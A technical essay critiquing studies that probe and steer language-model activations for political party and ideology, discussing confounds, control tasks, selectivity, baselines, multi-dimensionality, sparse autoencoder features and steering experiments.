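Training a probe on the average of *all* the token vectors at layer 0 would separate these explanations. The probe would have access to every word but to none of the model's later processing. If it reached 0.90, most of the rise between layers 0 and 14 would come from combining information about the words into one vector.

From layer 14 onwards, the probes trained on different folds also point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities close to or above 0.90 (1 would mean identical directions). This suggests that the direction is not mostly noise, although some similarity is expected because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their tweets. The similarity cannot rule out confounds, because they are the same in every fold.

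### The model's own guess

Tam also prompted the model to identify the party of each tweet's author, and it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. From the gap between this figure and the probe's accuracy, she infers that the model "encodes substantially more partisan signal than it explicitly reports", and that it uses this signal implicitly, through framing, tone and choice of sources.

She grants that accuracy and AUC measure different things. Many tweets carry no partisan signal, she points out, and these drag down accuracy while the probe simply scores them near the boundary. This is right as far as it goes, and a simple model shows how far. Suppose that a share *u* of each party's tweets contains no clue to the party, that the probe gives all of these a middling score, and that it puts every other tweet on the correct side. It then gets half of the clueless tweets right by luck. A comparison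 between two tweets becomes a coin toss only if *both* are clueless. So

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{u}{2}, \qquad \text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{u^2}{2}$$

An AUC of 0.935 corresponds to *u* = 0.36 and an accuracy of 82%. If the scores instead followed two bell curves of equal width, the same AUC would correspond to an accuracy of about 86%. The choice of measure therefore explains why a probe with an AUC of 0.935 might be right only slightly more than four times out of five. It does not explain the remaining gap of roughly 20 points between the probe and the model's answers.

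Part of the remainder could come from the model's cut-off between the parties. The training labels set the probe's cut-off, but the model had no such labels to set its own. In the bell-curve example, with equal numbers of tweets from each party, a model could rank tweets exactly as well as the probe but answer "Democrat" unless the evidence for "Republican" is overwhelming. If it labeled 99.6% of the Democratic tweets and about 29% of the Republican ones correctly, its accuracy would be 64.4%. Its answers would use everything it encodes, but with a bad cut-off.

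The probe also learned from about 150,000 labeled examples. It may have learned that a mention of cattle makes a Republican author more likely, or that a particular hashtag belonged to one party in one year. Llama answered without examples, so some of the gap between the two may come from what the probe learned from the labels rather than from information that Llama represents but does not express in its answers.

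A fairer comparison would use the probabilities that the model assigns to "Republican" and "Democrat" as the next word. Their ratio gives each tweet a score, and the AUC of these scores can be compared with the probe's without choosing a cut-off. The prompt could also include labelled tweets as examples. If the model's AUC were still near 0.75, which is what 64.4% accuracy implies in the simple model above, Tam would have good evidence that party is easier to read from the activations than from the answers. Testing her further claim that the model uses the signal implicitly would require an intervention such as steering or ablation.

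### What else separates the two parties' tweets

The dataset includes tweets from 2021 in which Senator Rick Scott complained of "#Bidenflation" and Senator Patty Murray promoted "#BuildBackBetter". A probe that had learned a list of hashtags could label both tweets without representing anything about taxes or the role of government. A list of topics would also be enough to label many tweets, because Republicans in that year's tweets often write about the southern border and Democrats about child care and voting rights.

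Suppose half of all tweets are about the border and half about child care, and each party writes 80% of the tweets on its favoured subject. A probe that detected only the subject would reach an AUC of 0.80, even though it couldn't distinguish a senator who wants a border wall from one who opposes it.

Party labels can also be confounded with opposition to the president. The tweets in Tam's dataset run from the last months of Barack Obama's presidency through Donald Trump's first term and the first two years of Joe Biden's. Attacks on the president come mostly from Democrats under Trump and mostly from Republicans under Biden, so if one period dominates the data, a probe can use opposition to predict party. One of the strongest Republican-leaning features that Tam extracted from the same layer responds to rhetoric against the administration. The dataset includes dates, so a researcher could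 train a probe on the Trump years and test it on the Biden years. A probe that relied on hostility to the president would then get the parties backwards and score below 0.5.

Members also have writing habits that can identify them. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, writes "ppl" for "people" and "wk" for "week". Other senators often mention their home state in tweets, and both of Wyoming's senators are Republicans. These cues aren't ideological, but a probe that can identify a tweet's author from them can predict the label perfectly.

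To show that many tweets carry no partisan signal, Tam cites Rand Paul, who wishes his followers a happy Festivus every December. Festivus is a joke holiday from a television comedy, and there is nothing Republican about it. But a probe trained on Paul's greetings from other years could label the next one correctly, because it would have learned that people who write about Festivus in this dataset are Republicans.

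### The same authors in training and test

Whether the probes could exploit such habits depends on how Tam divided the data. She reports five-fold cross-validation but does not say whether she kept each member's tweets together in one fold. The standard procedure assigns tweets to folds at random. If she used it, practically every author in the test data would also be in the training data. The dataset holds about 356 tweets for every seat in Congress, and even an author of ten tweets would have only about a one in ten million chance of having them all in the test fold.

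If that is what happened, 0.935 measures only how well a probe can label tweets by these people after training on many of their other tweets, labeled by party. It would not measure how well the probe does on a politician it has never encountered. Kim and colleagues did run that test on the probes for named lawmakers, fitting them on one half of Congress and evaluating them on the other.

Each tweet in the dataset comes with its author's Twitter handle, so anyone with the activations can easily put all of a member's tweets in the same fold and retrain the probe. If the AUC stayed near 0.93, the party signal would be common to many members, and the concern that the probe recognises authors would largely be resolved. A drop to 0.80 would mean that recognising individuals accounts for a good part of the published figure.

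The existing probes can also be checked on tweets with almost no content. One of Senator John Cornyn's tweets contains only "Ice cream?" and a link, and several senators of both parties posted tweets that contain only a link. A probe that detects only politics should score close to 0.5 on such tweets. A clearly higher score would suggest that it is picking up something else.

### Control tasks and selectivity

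Linguists who work with neural networks had the same difficulty before anyone probed for politics. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe that labels words as nouns or verbs can succeed by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without detecting how the sentence uses the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

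Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the corpus is labeled an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang call predicting these labels a control task, and they define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

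A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, labelled 97.2% of words with the correct part of speech and reproduced 71.2% of the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was just as accurate, at 97.3%, but reproduced 92.8% of the random labels. Its selectivity was 4.5, so its accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6. Linear probes had the highest selectivity, which supports their use by Kim and colleagues and by Tam. But even a linear probe has considerable capacity to memorise, since it reproduced 71.2% of labels assigned at random across a whole vocabulary.

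Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare layers, adding an untrained network for reference. The middle column follows from the other two.

| Linear probe on | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Judging by accuracy alone, the first layer seems to represent parts of speech slightly better than the second, and the second seems hardly better than a network that has learned nothing from context. But the second layer has higher selectivity, because individual words are harder to identify there and a probe has to get more of its accuracy from grammar. The long plateau in Tam's profile might hide a similar change. Probes at layers 14 and 30 could have almost the same AUC even if one depended much more on features of individual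 authors.

In his review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Yonatan Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A sentence rarely occurs twice, so a probe can't memorise a random label for it in training and reuse that label in testing. Congressional tweets avoid this problem because the label belongs to the author, who appears many times, so a control task can assign a random label to each author.

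### Random labels for members of Congress

A control task for Tam's data could give a random half of the Democrats the label 1 and the other half the label 0, and do the same with the Republicans. Every tweet would take its author's label. A researcher would then train a probe on four fifths of each member's tweets and test it on the rest.

Neither party has more 1s than the other, so detecting party doesn't help the probe predict them. A probe can beat 0.5 only if it picks up something that distinguishes some members' tweets from others', such as a home state, a favourite subject or a habit of abbreviating. A score above 0.5 would therefore show that the probe can detect authorship.

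Shuffling the labels among individual tweets would be no substitute. The shuffled labels would be unrelated to the authors, so the probe would score about 0.5 even if it could easily recognise Grassley's tweets. Kim and colleagues' permuted labels could not reveal author recognition either, because no lawmaker appeared in both halves of their data.

A linear probe's 4,096 weights are more than enough to fit arbitrary labels to the average activations of several hundred members. The probe is limited by how much the activations for each member's tweets vary around their average, so a member whose tweets are all alike will be easier to memorise than one whose tweets vary.

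A high score on the control would show only that the party probe *could* rely on authorship. To find out whether it does, we also need the test on new members. The invented figures below illustrate how to read the results together.

| Party labels, same members | Random labels, same members | Party labels, new members | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.93 | Authorship is hard to read, and party generalises |
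| 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.93 | Authorship is easy to read, but the party probe does not need it |
| 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.76 | Much of the party probe's success came from recognising members |

Training the probe on one tweet per senator would also be informative. Hewitt and Liang found that a part-of-speech probe needs fewer examples to learn the real task than to learn the random control task. With only one tweet from each senator, a probe has little chance to learn individual habits, so its AUC on other tweets mostly reflects what senators in the same party have in common.

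*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used almost the same controls on a different problem, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers trained probes on hidden states from different points in a chain of written reasoning to predict whether patching a state into the model would recover the answer. States from early in the chain recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave all states from the same position a single random label, as the scheme above does with members. The other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in AUC on Llama and 0.263 on Qwen.

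Shuffling party labels within each member of Congress's tweets makes no sense, since nearly all of a member's tweets have the same label. Shuffling them within each subject would work well, for example among tweets on the border and separately among tweets on child care. Each subject keeps its share of Republican authors, so the probe that detects only the subject still reaches 0.80 in the example above, and its selectivity is zero. Any advantage the real probe has over the shuffled one must come from something other than the subject.

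*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to the reasoning behind control tasks. Its new probing method reproduced 74.48% of the random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation may contain information useful for the control task even though the labels are random. If the activations make a word easy to identify, even a very weak probe can look up its label. The objection matters less for politics than for grammar, because a party probe that can use Grassley's name to find the right answer does not need to rely on politics, whether the recognition is due to the probe or the activations.

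High selectivity also doesn't guarantee that a probe detects political orientation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property in question, but this is too weak a test for a political probe. A probe that detected only hashtags might score 0.90 on party and not much above 0.5 on the random labels of members, because members of the same party share hashtags. Its selectivity would be high even though it had learned only which hashtags go with which party.

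### Words, untrained models and upper limits

For slogans, the natural comparison is a classifier that counts words and short phrases. It gives each one a weight, adds up the weights of those in a tweet and predicts a party from the total. It uses no neural network and no information about word order beyond the short phrases. Political scientists get useful results from wording alone. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* applies a text-scaling model to congressional tweets, Facebook posts and newsletters to place each message on a spectrum from extremely Democratic to extremely Republican.

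Tam reports no word-count baseline, so we cannot tell how close a word-count classifier would come to the probe's AUC of 0.935. If one trained on the same folds reached 0.92, the probe's AUC would no longer be evidence that it detects anything more abstract than vocabulary. The probe might still do so, since two methods can succeed for different reasons. The comparison is more informative when the test data differ from the training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for harmful requests were nearly perfect on familiar data but failed badly on unseen datasets. It also compared the probes with a classifier based on word sequences to test whether they had learned surface patterns.

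A similar experiment with politics would hold out a whole subject, for example by training on every tweet except those about immigration and then testing on immigration alone, where both parties use words like "border" but want different policies. A classifier based on word counts would lose many of its most useful words, so its accuracy should fall much more than that of a probe that responded to something like a left–right outlook.

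Belinkov describes two further reference points for a probe's score, one lower and one upper. The lower one is the score of a probe trained on the same network with random weights. An untrained Llama has learned nothing about politics, but its layers still mix information from the tweet's words into the last token, and a probe may be able to use some of it. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the probe on the untrained network scored within a point of the probe on the trained one. Only the part of an AUC that exceeds the untrained network's can be due to what the model learned.

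The upper reference point is a model trained only to predict party from tweets. Even this model would score below 1, because some tweets, like Cornyn's, give no clue about party. If it scored 0.94, Tam's probe would be recovering practically all the party information in the tweets. If it scored 0.98, a fair amount of that information would be missing from layer 18, or present in a form that a linear probe can't use.

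### Information that a model does not need

If a probe passed all of these tests, it could decode party from the wording of new politicians on new subjects. Would that at least suggest that the model needs the information for something?

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this inference on small networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a version of the training data in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a network learn the task. They then froze the trained network and trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing would be right half the time.

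The probe was about as accurate as it was on a network trained on ordinary sentences. With the simplest network, which adds up the word vectors, it reached 82.2%, compared with 82.4% after ordinary training on the same amount of data. Experiments on whether the subject or object was singular gave similar results. The researchers had also kept words associated with the label from appearing in both the training and test data, so memorising those words cannot explain the probe's accuracy.

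Most of the information had come from the word vectors, which had already been learned from a large corpus. When Ravichander and colleagues started the simplest network from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, which is still above chance. In a separate experiment with artificial data, they found that networks could encode a property that was pure noise with respect to the networks' task.

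Llama 3.1 was originally trained to predict text of every kind, and a speaker's party is surely useful for predicting some of it, such as the next lines of a congressional speech. But detecting party with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it for a particular answer. When someone asks Llama which car to buy and mentions gun control in passing, a probe may well detect the user's likely party in the activations, but the answer about cars need not depend on it.

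### A probe with a demanding baseline

A study with no political content shows what good controls look like. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models contradictory instructions from a developer and a user. For example, the developer might ask for an answer in JSON and the user for plain prose. They combined 41 such conflicts with various tasks and styles of wording, then probed Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction it would follow.

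The best linear probe trained by Balp-Straffon and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so that guessing gives 0.5). As a baseline, they trained a classifier only on a description of each prompt: which conflict it contained, the style of each instruction, and which instruction came from the developer. This classifier reached 0.80. Llama nearly always resolves some of the conflicts in the same way, so knowing the conflict is often enough to predict the outcome. The activations therefore added 17 points, rather than the 47 points over guessing that most papers would report. With shuffled labels, probe accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498. In two other models, the probes beat the equivalent baselines by 20 and 16 points.

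The choice of baseline also affects how we interpret the other probes. A mean-difference probe reached 0.81, which is well above a baseline of 0.5 but only 0.01 above a baseline of 0.80. Logistic regression, the method Tam used, reached 0.92.

Even this baseline may be too easy to beat, because it adds up a separate contribution from each feature of the prompt and cannot represent combinations of features. If Llama tends to produce JSON regardless of who asks for it, then predicting whether the developer or the user wins requires knowing both the format and who requested it. A baseline that allowed for combinations might well exceed 0.80 and shrink the 17-point gap.

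The equivalent for congressional tweets would be a classifier that receives the date, subject, length, hashtags and any state mentioned, alone and in combination, but no activations. It would need very little computing compared with the more than 1,000 hours of GPU time that Tam spent developing her method. If it reached 0.85, the baseline for her 0.935 would be 0.85, not 0.5.

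## Whether political orientation is one direction or several

Every probe described so far produced a single direction, because a linear probe fitted to a single score, or to a choice between two parties, can only return one set of weights. If a model represented a senator's views on taxes separately from her views on abortion, the probe would return the mixture of the two that best predicted the label, and its accuracy would not show that the model represented them separately.

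Politicians' opinions also tend to come in bundles. A member of Congress who wants higher taxes on the rich usually supports abortion rights too. To see how much this can hide, suppose every politician has an economic score and a social score, that the two scores have the same spread, and that the left–right label is their sum. If the correlation between the scores is $r$, a probe that detects only the economic score has a correlation with the label of

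$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

With $r$ = 0.9, this is 0.97. The probe would look like an almost perfect measure of left and right, even though it misses one of the label's two parts.

Opinions are less strongly correlated in some other data. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.48 between two scores for the party programmes in the Manifesto Project. One is a left–right score that mostly reflects economics. The other is GAL-TAN, which runs from green, alternative and liberal to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Even with a correlation of 0.48, the economic probe in the example would reach 0.86. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to count dimensions, and the informative cases are parties that are left-wing on one scale and right-wing on the other.

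### Four dimensions instead of one

A single left-right scale can hide differences between a party's positions on different issues. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of France's National Front, which is often described as far right but has economic policies that lean left. Hu, Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by finding a separate direction for each of four dimensions from 8values, an online political quiz.

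| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole | Subjects include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | equality | market | jobs, taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | globe | nation | immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | liberty | authority | voting rights, guns, abortion |
| Society | progress | tradition | religion, education, LGBTQ issues |

Hu and colleagues collected 970 headlines from the news site AllSides and had GPT-4o comment on each from the left and the right, which produced about 10,000 statements. One headline was about share prices soaring while the public remained gloomy. The left-wing comment was that the benefits of growth are unevenly distributed, and the right-wing comment was that high taxes are to blame and there should be a flat tax.

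They then fed the statements to eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token in every layer. From these activations they calculated a mean-difference direction and the weights of a logistic regression. They also used RepE, which subtracts one statement's activation from the other's in each pair and takes the first principal component of the differences, roughly the direction in which the differences vary most.

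Hu and colleagues tested whether the dimensions were separate by measuring the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the RepE directions for economic equality and civil authority had a cosine of 0.85, although economic equality is a left pole and civil authority a right pole. At layer 28 the cosine was −0.17. They conclude that the two concepts are entangled in the early layers and separated in the later ones.

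The 0.85 may be due more to vocabulary than to politics. "Regulation" is a keyword for both the equality and authority statements, and early layers mostly reflect the words of a text. The fall to −0.17 is also ambiguous. Each dimension has its own headlines, so directions learned from comments on taxes and on abortion could differ simply because the subjects differ. A control would be to learn one direction from the tax headlines and another from the banking headlines, both of which are economic. If those two were as far apart as the economic and civil directions, the model would be separating subjects, and the four dimensions would have no special status.

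A cosine of −0.17 also doesn't quite mean that the equality and authority directions are unrelated. Authority is the opposite pole to liberty, so reversing its direction gives equality and liberty a cosine of about +0.17. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Real activations are far from evenly spread, so larger values can arise by chance, but 0.17 could also reflect a weak left–right component common to both dimensions. The instructions given to GPT-4o could have introduced this component, since they included a general political leaning as well as the specific concept to support.

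### Detecting and shifting the four dimensions

Hu and colleagues tested each direction on statements left out of the training. Accuracy at the best layer for each dimension, averaged over the four dimensions, was 92 to 96% for logistic regression, 64 to 92% for the mean difference and 50 to 84% for RepE, depending on the model.

Some of the difference between methods may come from where they put the boundary between the two groups of statements. For the mean difference and RepE, Hu and colleagues classified a statement by whether its dot product with the direction was positive or negative. But the two groups' dot products need not fall on opposite sides of zero, as the ablation example with five speakers showed. RepE's accuracy on the civil dimension in Gemma-1B was exactly 50%, which is what a method gets if it puts every statement on the same side and the two groups are the same size.

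The detection prompts also ended with the words "The leaning is", so a probe may be picking up an answer that the model computed because the prompt called for one. The information would still be decodable, but the result might be lower if the model were reading the news without being asked for its leaning.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained on all the statements with a single left–right label also did well on held-out GPT-4o statements. Its accuracy fell on material from other sources, the 8values questions and an AllSides bias quiz, while the four specialised probes stayed accurate. They see this as the advantage of finer distinctions. In one of their comparisons, though, they tested each specialised probe only on statements from its own dimension, but tested the general probe on statements from all four.

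In the other comparison, every probe was tested on the whole collection. High accuracy on that test would be poor evidence for separate dimensions, because an economic probe that can sort opinions about abortion and religion must be detecting something those opinions share with opinions about taxes, such as a general left–right direction.

Hu and colleagues added the directions to activations in layers 15 to 25 and prompted Mistral-7B about inheritance as a legitimate form of wealth. Steering left produced the objection that inheritance doesn't reflect personal effort, while steering right produced a description of inheritance as a fantastic way to pass on assets. When they increased the rightward strength from 2 to 2.5, the output became a string of repeated phrases about believing and agreeing.

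When Hu and colleagues asked a model about raising taxes on the rich, a rightward push made "negative" the most likely next word in the later layers, but the last two layers replaced it with "subject", apparently the start of a remark that the question is subjective. They give examples like this but no success rate over many prompts. They also don't report whether a push along the economic direction leaves answers about guns or religion unchanged, which would be the best evidence that the model uses the dimensions separately.

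### The gap between the mean difference and the probe

*The Amplifying Mirror* offers a different argument for several dimensions. At layer 18, Tam's trained probe had an AUC of 0.945, but the mean-difference direction, which is the line between the two parties' averages, reached only 0.715. Tam infers that the representation of party is multi-dimensional because this line doesn't capture it.

But the trained probe's AUC of 0.945, like the 0.715, comes from taking the dot product of each activation with a single vector. The comparison shows that one direction separates the parties better than another. Correlated noise can produce this difference even when the parties differ along only one direction.

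Suppose activations have two entries, and that the Republican average minus the Democratic average is (1, 0). Within each party, the activations follow a bell-shaped distribution with this covariance matrix:

$$\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1.9 \\ 1.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. The 1.9 is their covariance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.95. For any direction $w$,

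$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2\, w^{\top} \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The numerator is the distance between the parties' averages along $w$, and $w^{\top} \Sigma\, w$ is the variance within a party along $w$. The direction with the highest AUC is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which here points along (1, −1.9).

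| Direction | Distance between averages | Variance within a party | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Covariance-adjusted, (1, −1.9) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.87 |

The second entry has the same average in both parties, so it does not indicate party on its own, but it is useful because it tracks the noise in the first entry. For example, if the first entry reflected both party and tweet length, and the second mostly reflected length, subtracting 1.9 times the second from the first would remove most of the effect of length and leave the party difference intact. Logistic regression finds weights like these, while the mean difference does not account for the noise.

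The adjustment in this example increases the ratio of the separation between the parties to the spread within them by a factor of 3.2. Assuming normal distributions, going from 0.715 to Tam's cross-validated 0.935 requires a factor of about 2.7. Two entries are therefore enough to produce a larger gap than hers, and Llama has 4,096 entries.

The gap is smaller for some other concepts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared mean-difference and logistic regression directions for compassion and honesty in two models. The average cosine between them was 0.94 to 0.99 for compassion in both models and for honesty in Llama, but 0.80 for honesty in Qwen. The cosine in the worked example is 0.47. Computing it for Tam's two directions would show how much the probe departs from the mean difference to cancel noise.

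A common follow-up test deletes the probe's direction and trains another probe on what remains, but this can mislead for the same reason. In the example, deleting the component along (1, −1.9) leaves 88% of the distance between the parties' averages, and a new probe reaches an AUC of 0.61. An experimenter might take this for a second political dimension, although the averages differ along only one line. Deleting the component along the mean difference instead makes the averages equal, and no linear probe can then exceed an AUC of 0.5. So a model that still leans one way after an experimenter ablates the probe's direction isn't proof of several dimensions either.

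The difference between the average activations of two groups is always a single direction, however complicated the representation. Finding more dimensions requires more labels, such as separate scores for economic and social policy, or labels for more than two parties.

### Splitting the direction into features

Tam also trained sparse autoencoders to test whether her direction is one broad political feature or a sum of many narrower ones. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction in the dictionary a feature, and hope that it corresponds to something a person can recognise.

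Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features for each layer. The first version only discouraged the use of many features and used more than 27,000 of them for a typical activation, so she switched to a design that allows at most 64 per activation. She then trained a probe to predict party from the features and compared it with the probe on the raw activations.

At layer 18, the sparse autoencoder's features gave an AUC of 0.911 and the activations gave 0.935. At the final layer, both reached about 0.94. Tam concludes that party is at first spread over more directions than 64 active features can efficiently capture, and becomes concentrated in fewer directions by the end of the network. But a sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the whole activation, so those 64 features must also represent the tweet's subject, grammar and other information. The 0.024 gap at layer 18 may reflect how little party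 contributes to the activation there compared with this other information. Training more autoencoders with 32 or 128 active features would show how much the gap depends on the number of active features.

Tam read the thirty tweets that most strongly activated each of the ten features with the largest weights in the party probe. She found five of the features recognisably partisan. One responds to Democratic tweets about voting rights and democracy, and another to Republican attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. For each of these two, all thirty tweets came from one party. The tweets for the other three partisan features split 30 to 0, 29 to 1 and 28 to 2 between the parties.

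The remaining five are harder to interpret. One responds to angry exchanges on both sides, with 16 of its 30 tweets from one party and 14 from the other. Tam attributes its place in the top ten to how much its activation varies. It may also help by cancelling noise, which is why the second entry in the worked example received the larger weight despite having no connection with party. If heated language also activates some of the partisan features, a probe could do better by subtracting a measure of general hostility.

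An unrelated feature would produce thirty tweets from one party only about once in 500 million tries, so this isn't a coincidence. But Tam picked these features from 32,768 because they had large weights for predicting party, so a strong connection with party is expected, and the tweets' recognisable theme is more informative.

The top thirty tweets also show only what activates the feature most strongly. With 64 features active per tweet, the average feature is active on about 370 of the 190,491 tweets, and features this useful for predicting party are probably active on many more. A feature could respond strongly to tweets about voting rights but also weakly to any mention of Georgia. The thirty tweets might also come mostly from a few members or from one week's debate. A better check would sample tweets across the feature's full range of activation, hide the members' parties from the people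 judging the theme, and count how often the feature fails to respond to tweets about voting rights.

The five themes are some evidence that Tam's direction combines several kinds of partisan language, but they don't show how many political dimensions the model has. A larger dictionary might split the voting-rights feature into postal ballots and redistricting, and a smaller one might merge it with other Democratic themes.

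### Overlap with other concepts

Even a single, well-defined political direction would overlap with directions for other things. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.4, moving an activation 10 units along one also moves it 4 units along the other. Only an experiment can show whether this also changes the model's answers.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested this with 32 pairs of opposites, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. They built a mean-difference direction for each pair from ten pairs of words, mainly in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model whether it associated a word, such as "piano", more with soft or with hard. While the model processed the question, they added the beautiful–ugly direction to the activations for "piano" only, so any effect on the answer had to come from a change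 in how the model represented the word.

Pushing a word along one direction changed its ratings on the others, and the size and sign of the change followed the cosine between the directions. These effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model. The effects on the rating that matched the direction were also weaker, by a factor of about ten, which suggests that steering has less effect on the larger model in general rather than that its concepts are further apart. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) had earlier tested the same prediction by changing the word vectors at the model's input.

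The overlaps between directions resemble the associations people make between the same scales. Kozlowski and Boutyline compared the cosines with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words, and found that pairs of scales on which people rated words similarly had directions closer together. Three principal components accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the directions were all perpendicular, three components would account for about 9%. *Steering Geometry* (2026) found a similar pattern for human values. The cosines between its steering directions correlated with the relations predicted by an established psychological theory, Schwartz's theory of values.

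None of the 32 pairs is political, but Kozlowski and colleagues later added a liberal–conservative direction to the set. In Llama 3.1 8B with no system prompt, its cosines with good–bad, strong–weak, wise–foolish, successful–unsuccessful and us–them were all between −0.03 and 0.10. Steering along it should therefore have little direct effect on those judgments. The angles change considerably when the model adopts a political persona. Across all 33 directions, the correlation between cosine and spillover was 0.59 with a liberal persona and 0.74 with a conservative one.

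A political direction can have a near-zero cosine with "good" and still overlap with religion, rural life, formality or anger. Researchers call a direction political because they built it from political labels, but it can also represent other things. Suppose a direction built from party labels has a cosine of 0.4 with a direction that separates religious from secular language. Steering to the right would then also make a text more religious, and a reader might take the religious wording as a sign that the political steering had worked.

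An experimenter could subtract the religious component and test whether the remainder still separates the parties and changes the model's positions on taxes. If it did neither, "political" would be the wrong name for the original direction. But religious commitment is part of what distinguishes American conservatives from liberals, so removing it could remove some of the politics as well. Measuring how the original direction affects both religious wording and positions on taxes is probably more informative. If steering along it changes religious wording as much as positions on taxes, "political steering" is a poor description of the effect.

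### Evidence from multi-party systems

With more than two parties, the data can show whether one line is enough. The average activations of seven groups can spread over as many as six dimensions, so finding them close to a line, in order from left to right, would be evidence for a single axis. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) lists seven groups from left to right but notes that this order doesn't hold for every issue. Nourji's probes for the same parliament were fitted to one left–right score, so they could not reveal a second dimension.

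*Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (2025) used a more suitable design, training a separate probe to distinguish each party from all the others. It did this to find the parts of the network that promote words linked to each party, but such data could also be used to check whether the party averages lie on one line.

*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) examined the economy and globalization separately in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each subject, the activations for left, centre and right texts fell roughly in order along a main direction at layer 28. This suggests a graded scale within each subject, rather than two opposed clusters. Whether the two subjects share a scale depends on the angle between their directions and on whether a probe for one subject can order texts about the other.

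Researchers can also reduce multi-party data to one dimension before they train a probe. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026) describes a scale that puts Die Linke at one end of a semicircle, the economically liberal FDP in the middle and the AfD at the other end. It places the remaining parties by how closely their answers to a set of policy statements match those of the reference parties. A probe fitted to these positions would return one direction, as it would for Congress.

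Studies of what models write suggest that their positions on different issues also tend to go together. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) found a high correlation between models' economic and social leanings on the Political Compass test. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), seven models took the 8values quiz under personas that combined positions on economics and government, such as a left-wing authoritarian. No model's answers covered the full range of combinations, but the study used only four personas and may have missed combinations the models can produce. Other instructions in the study barely changed the models' positions on the diplomatic dimension.

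A model could represent economic and cultural views along two separate directions and still answer consistently left or consistently right, because most people in its training text hold opinions that line up this way. To tell whether a model has one direction or two, researchers need labels for parties that mix left and right positions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses expert ratings that score parties separately on economics and on cultural issues (GAL-TAN), and researchers could train a probe on each score. If the economic probe put a party like the National Front on the left and the GAL-TAN probe put it on the right, the model would have at least two political directions. If both put it on the far right, they would probably be detecting the party's general reputation.

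## Steering experiments: changing the direction and watching the output

Steering can provide evidence about whether a model's output depends on a political direction, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged, so if the text becomes more conservative, the vector caused the change, apart from any randomness in sampling.

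### Statements on nine issues

Kim and colleagues steered the three chat models using the probes they had trained on lawmakers' names. They asked each model for a statement about an issue and began its answer with "Regarding [issue], I believe that". At every token, they added the probes' weights, scaled by a strength α, to the outputs of the *K* most predictive attention heads. Negative strengths should push the text left and positive ones right. They generated one essay for each combination of three models, nine issues, six values of *K* from 16 to 96 and seven strengths from −30 to 30, for a total of 1,134 essays.

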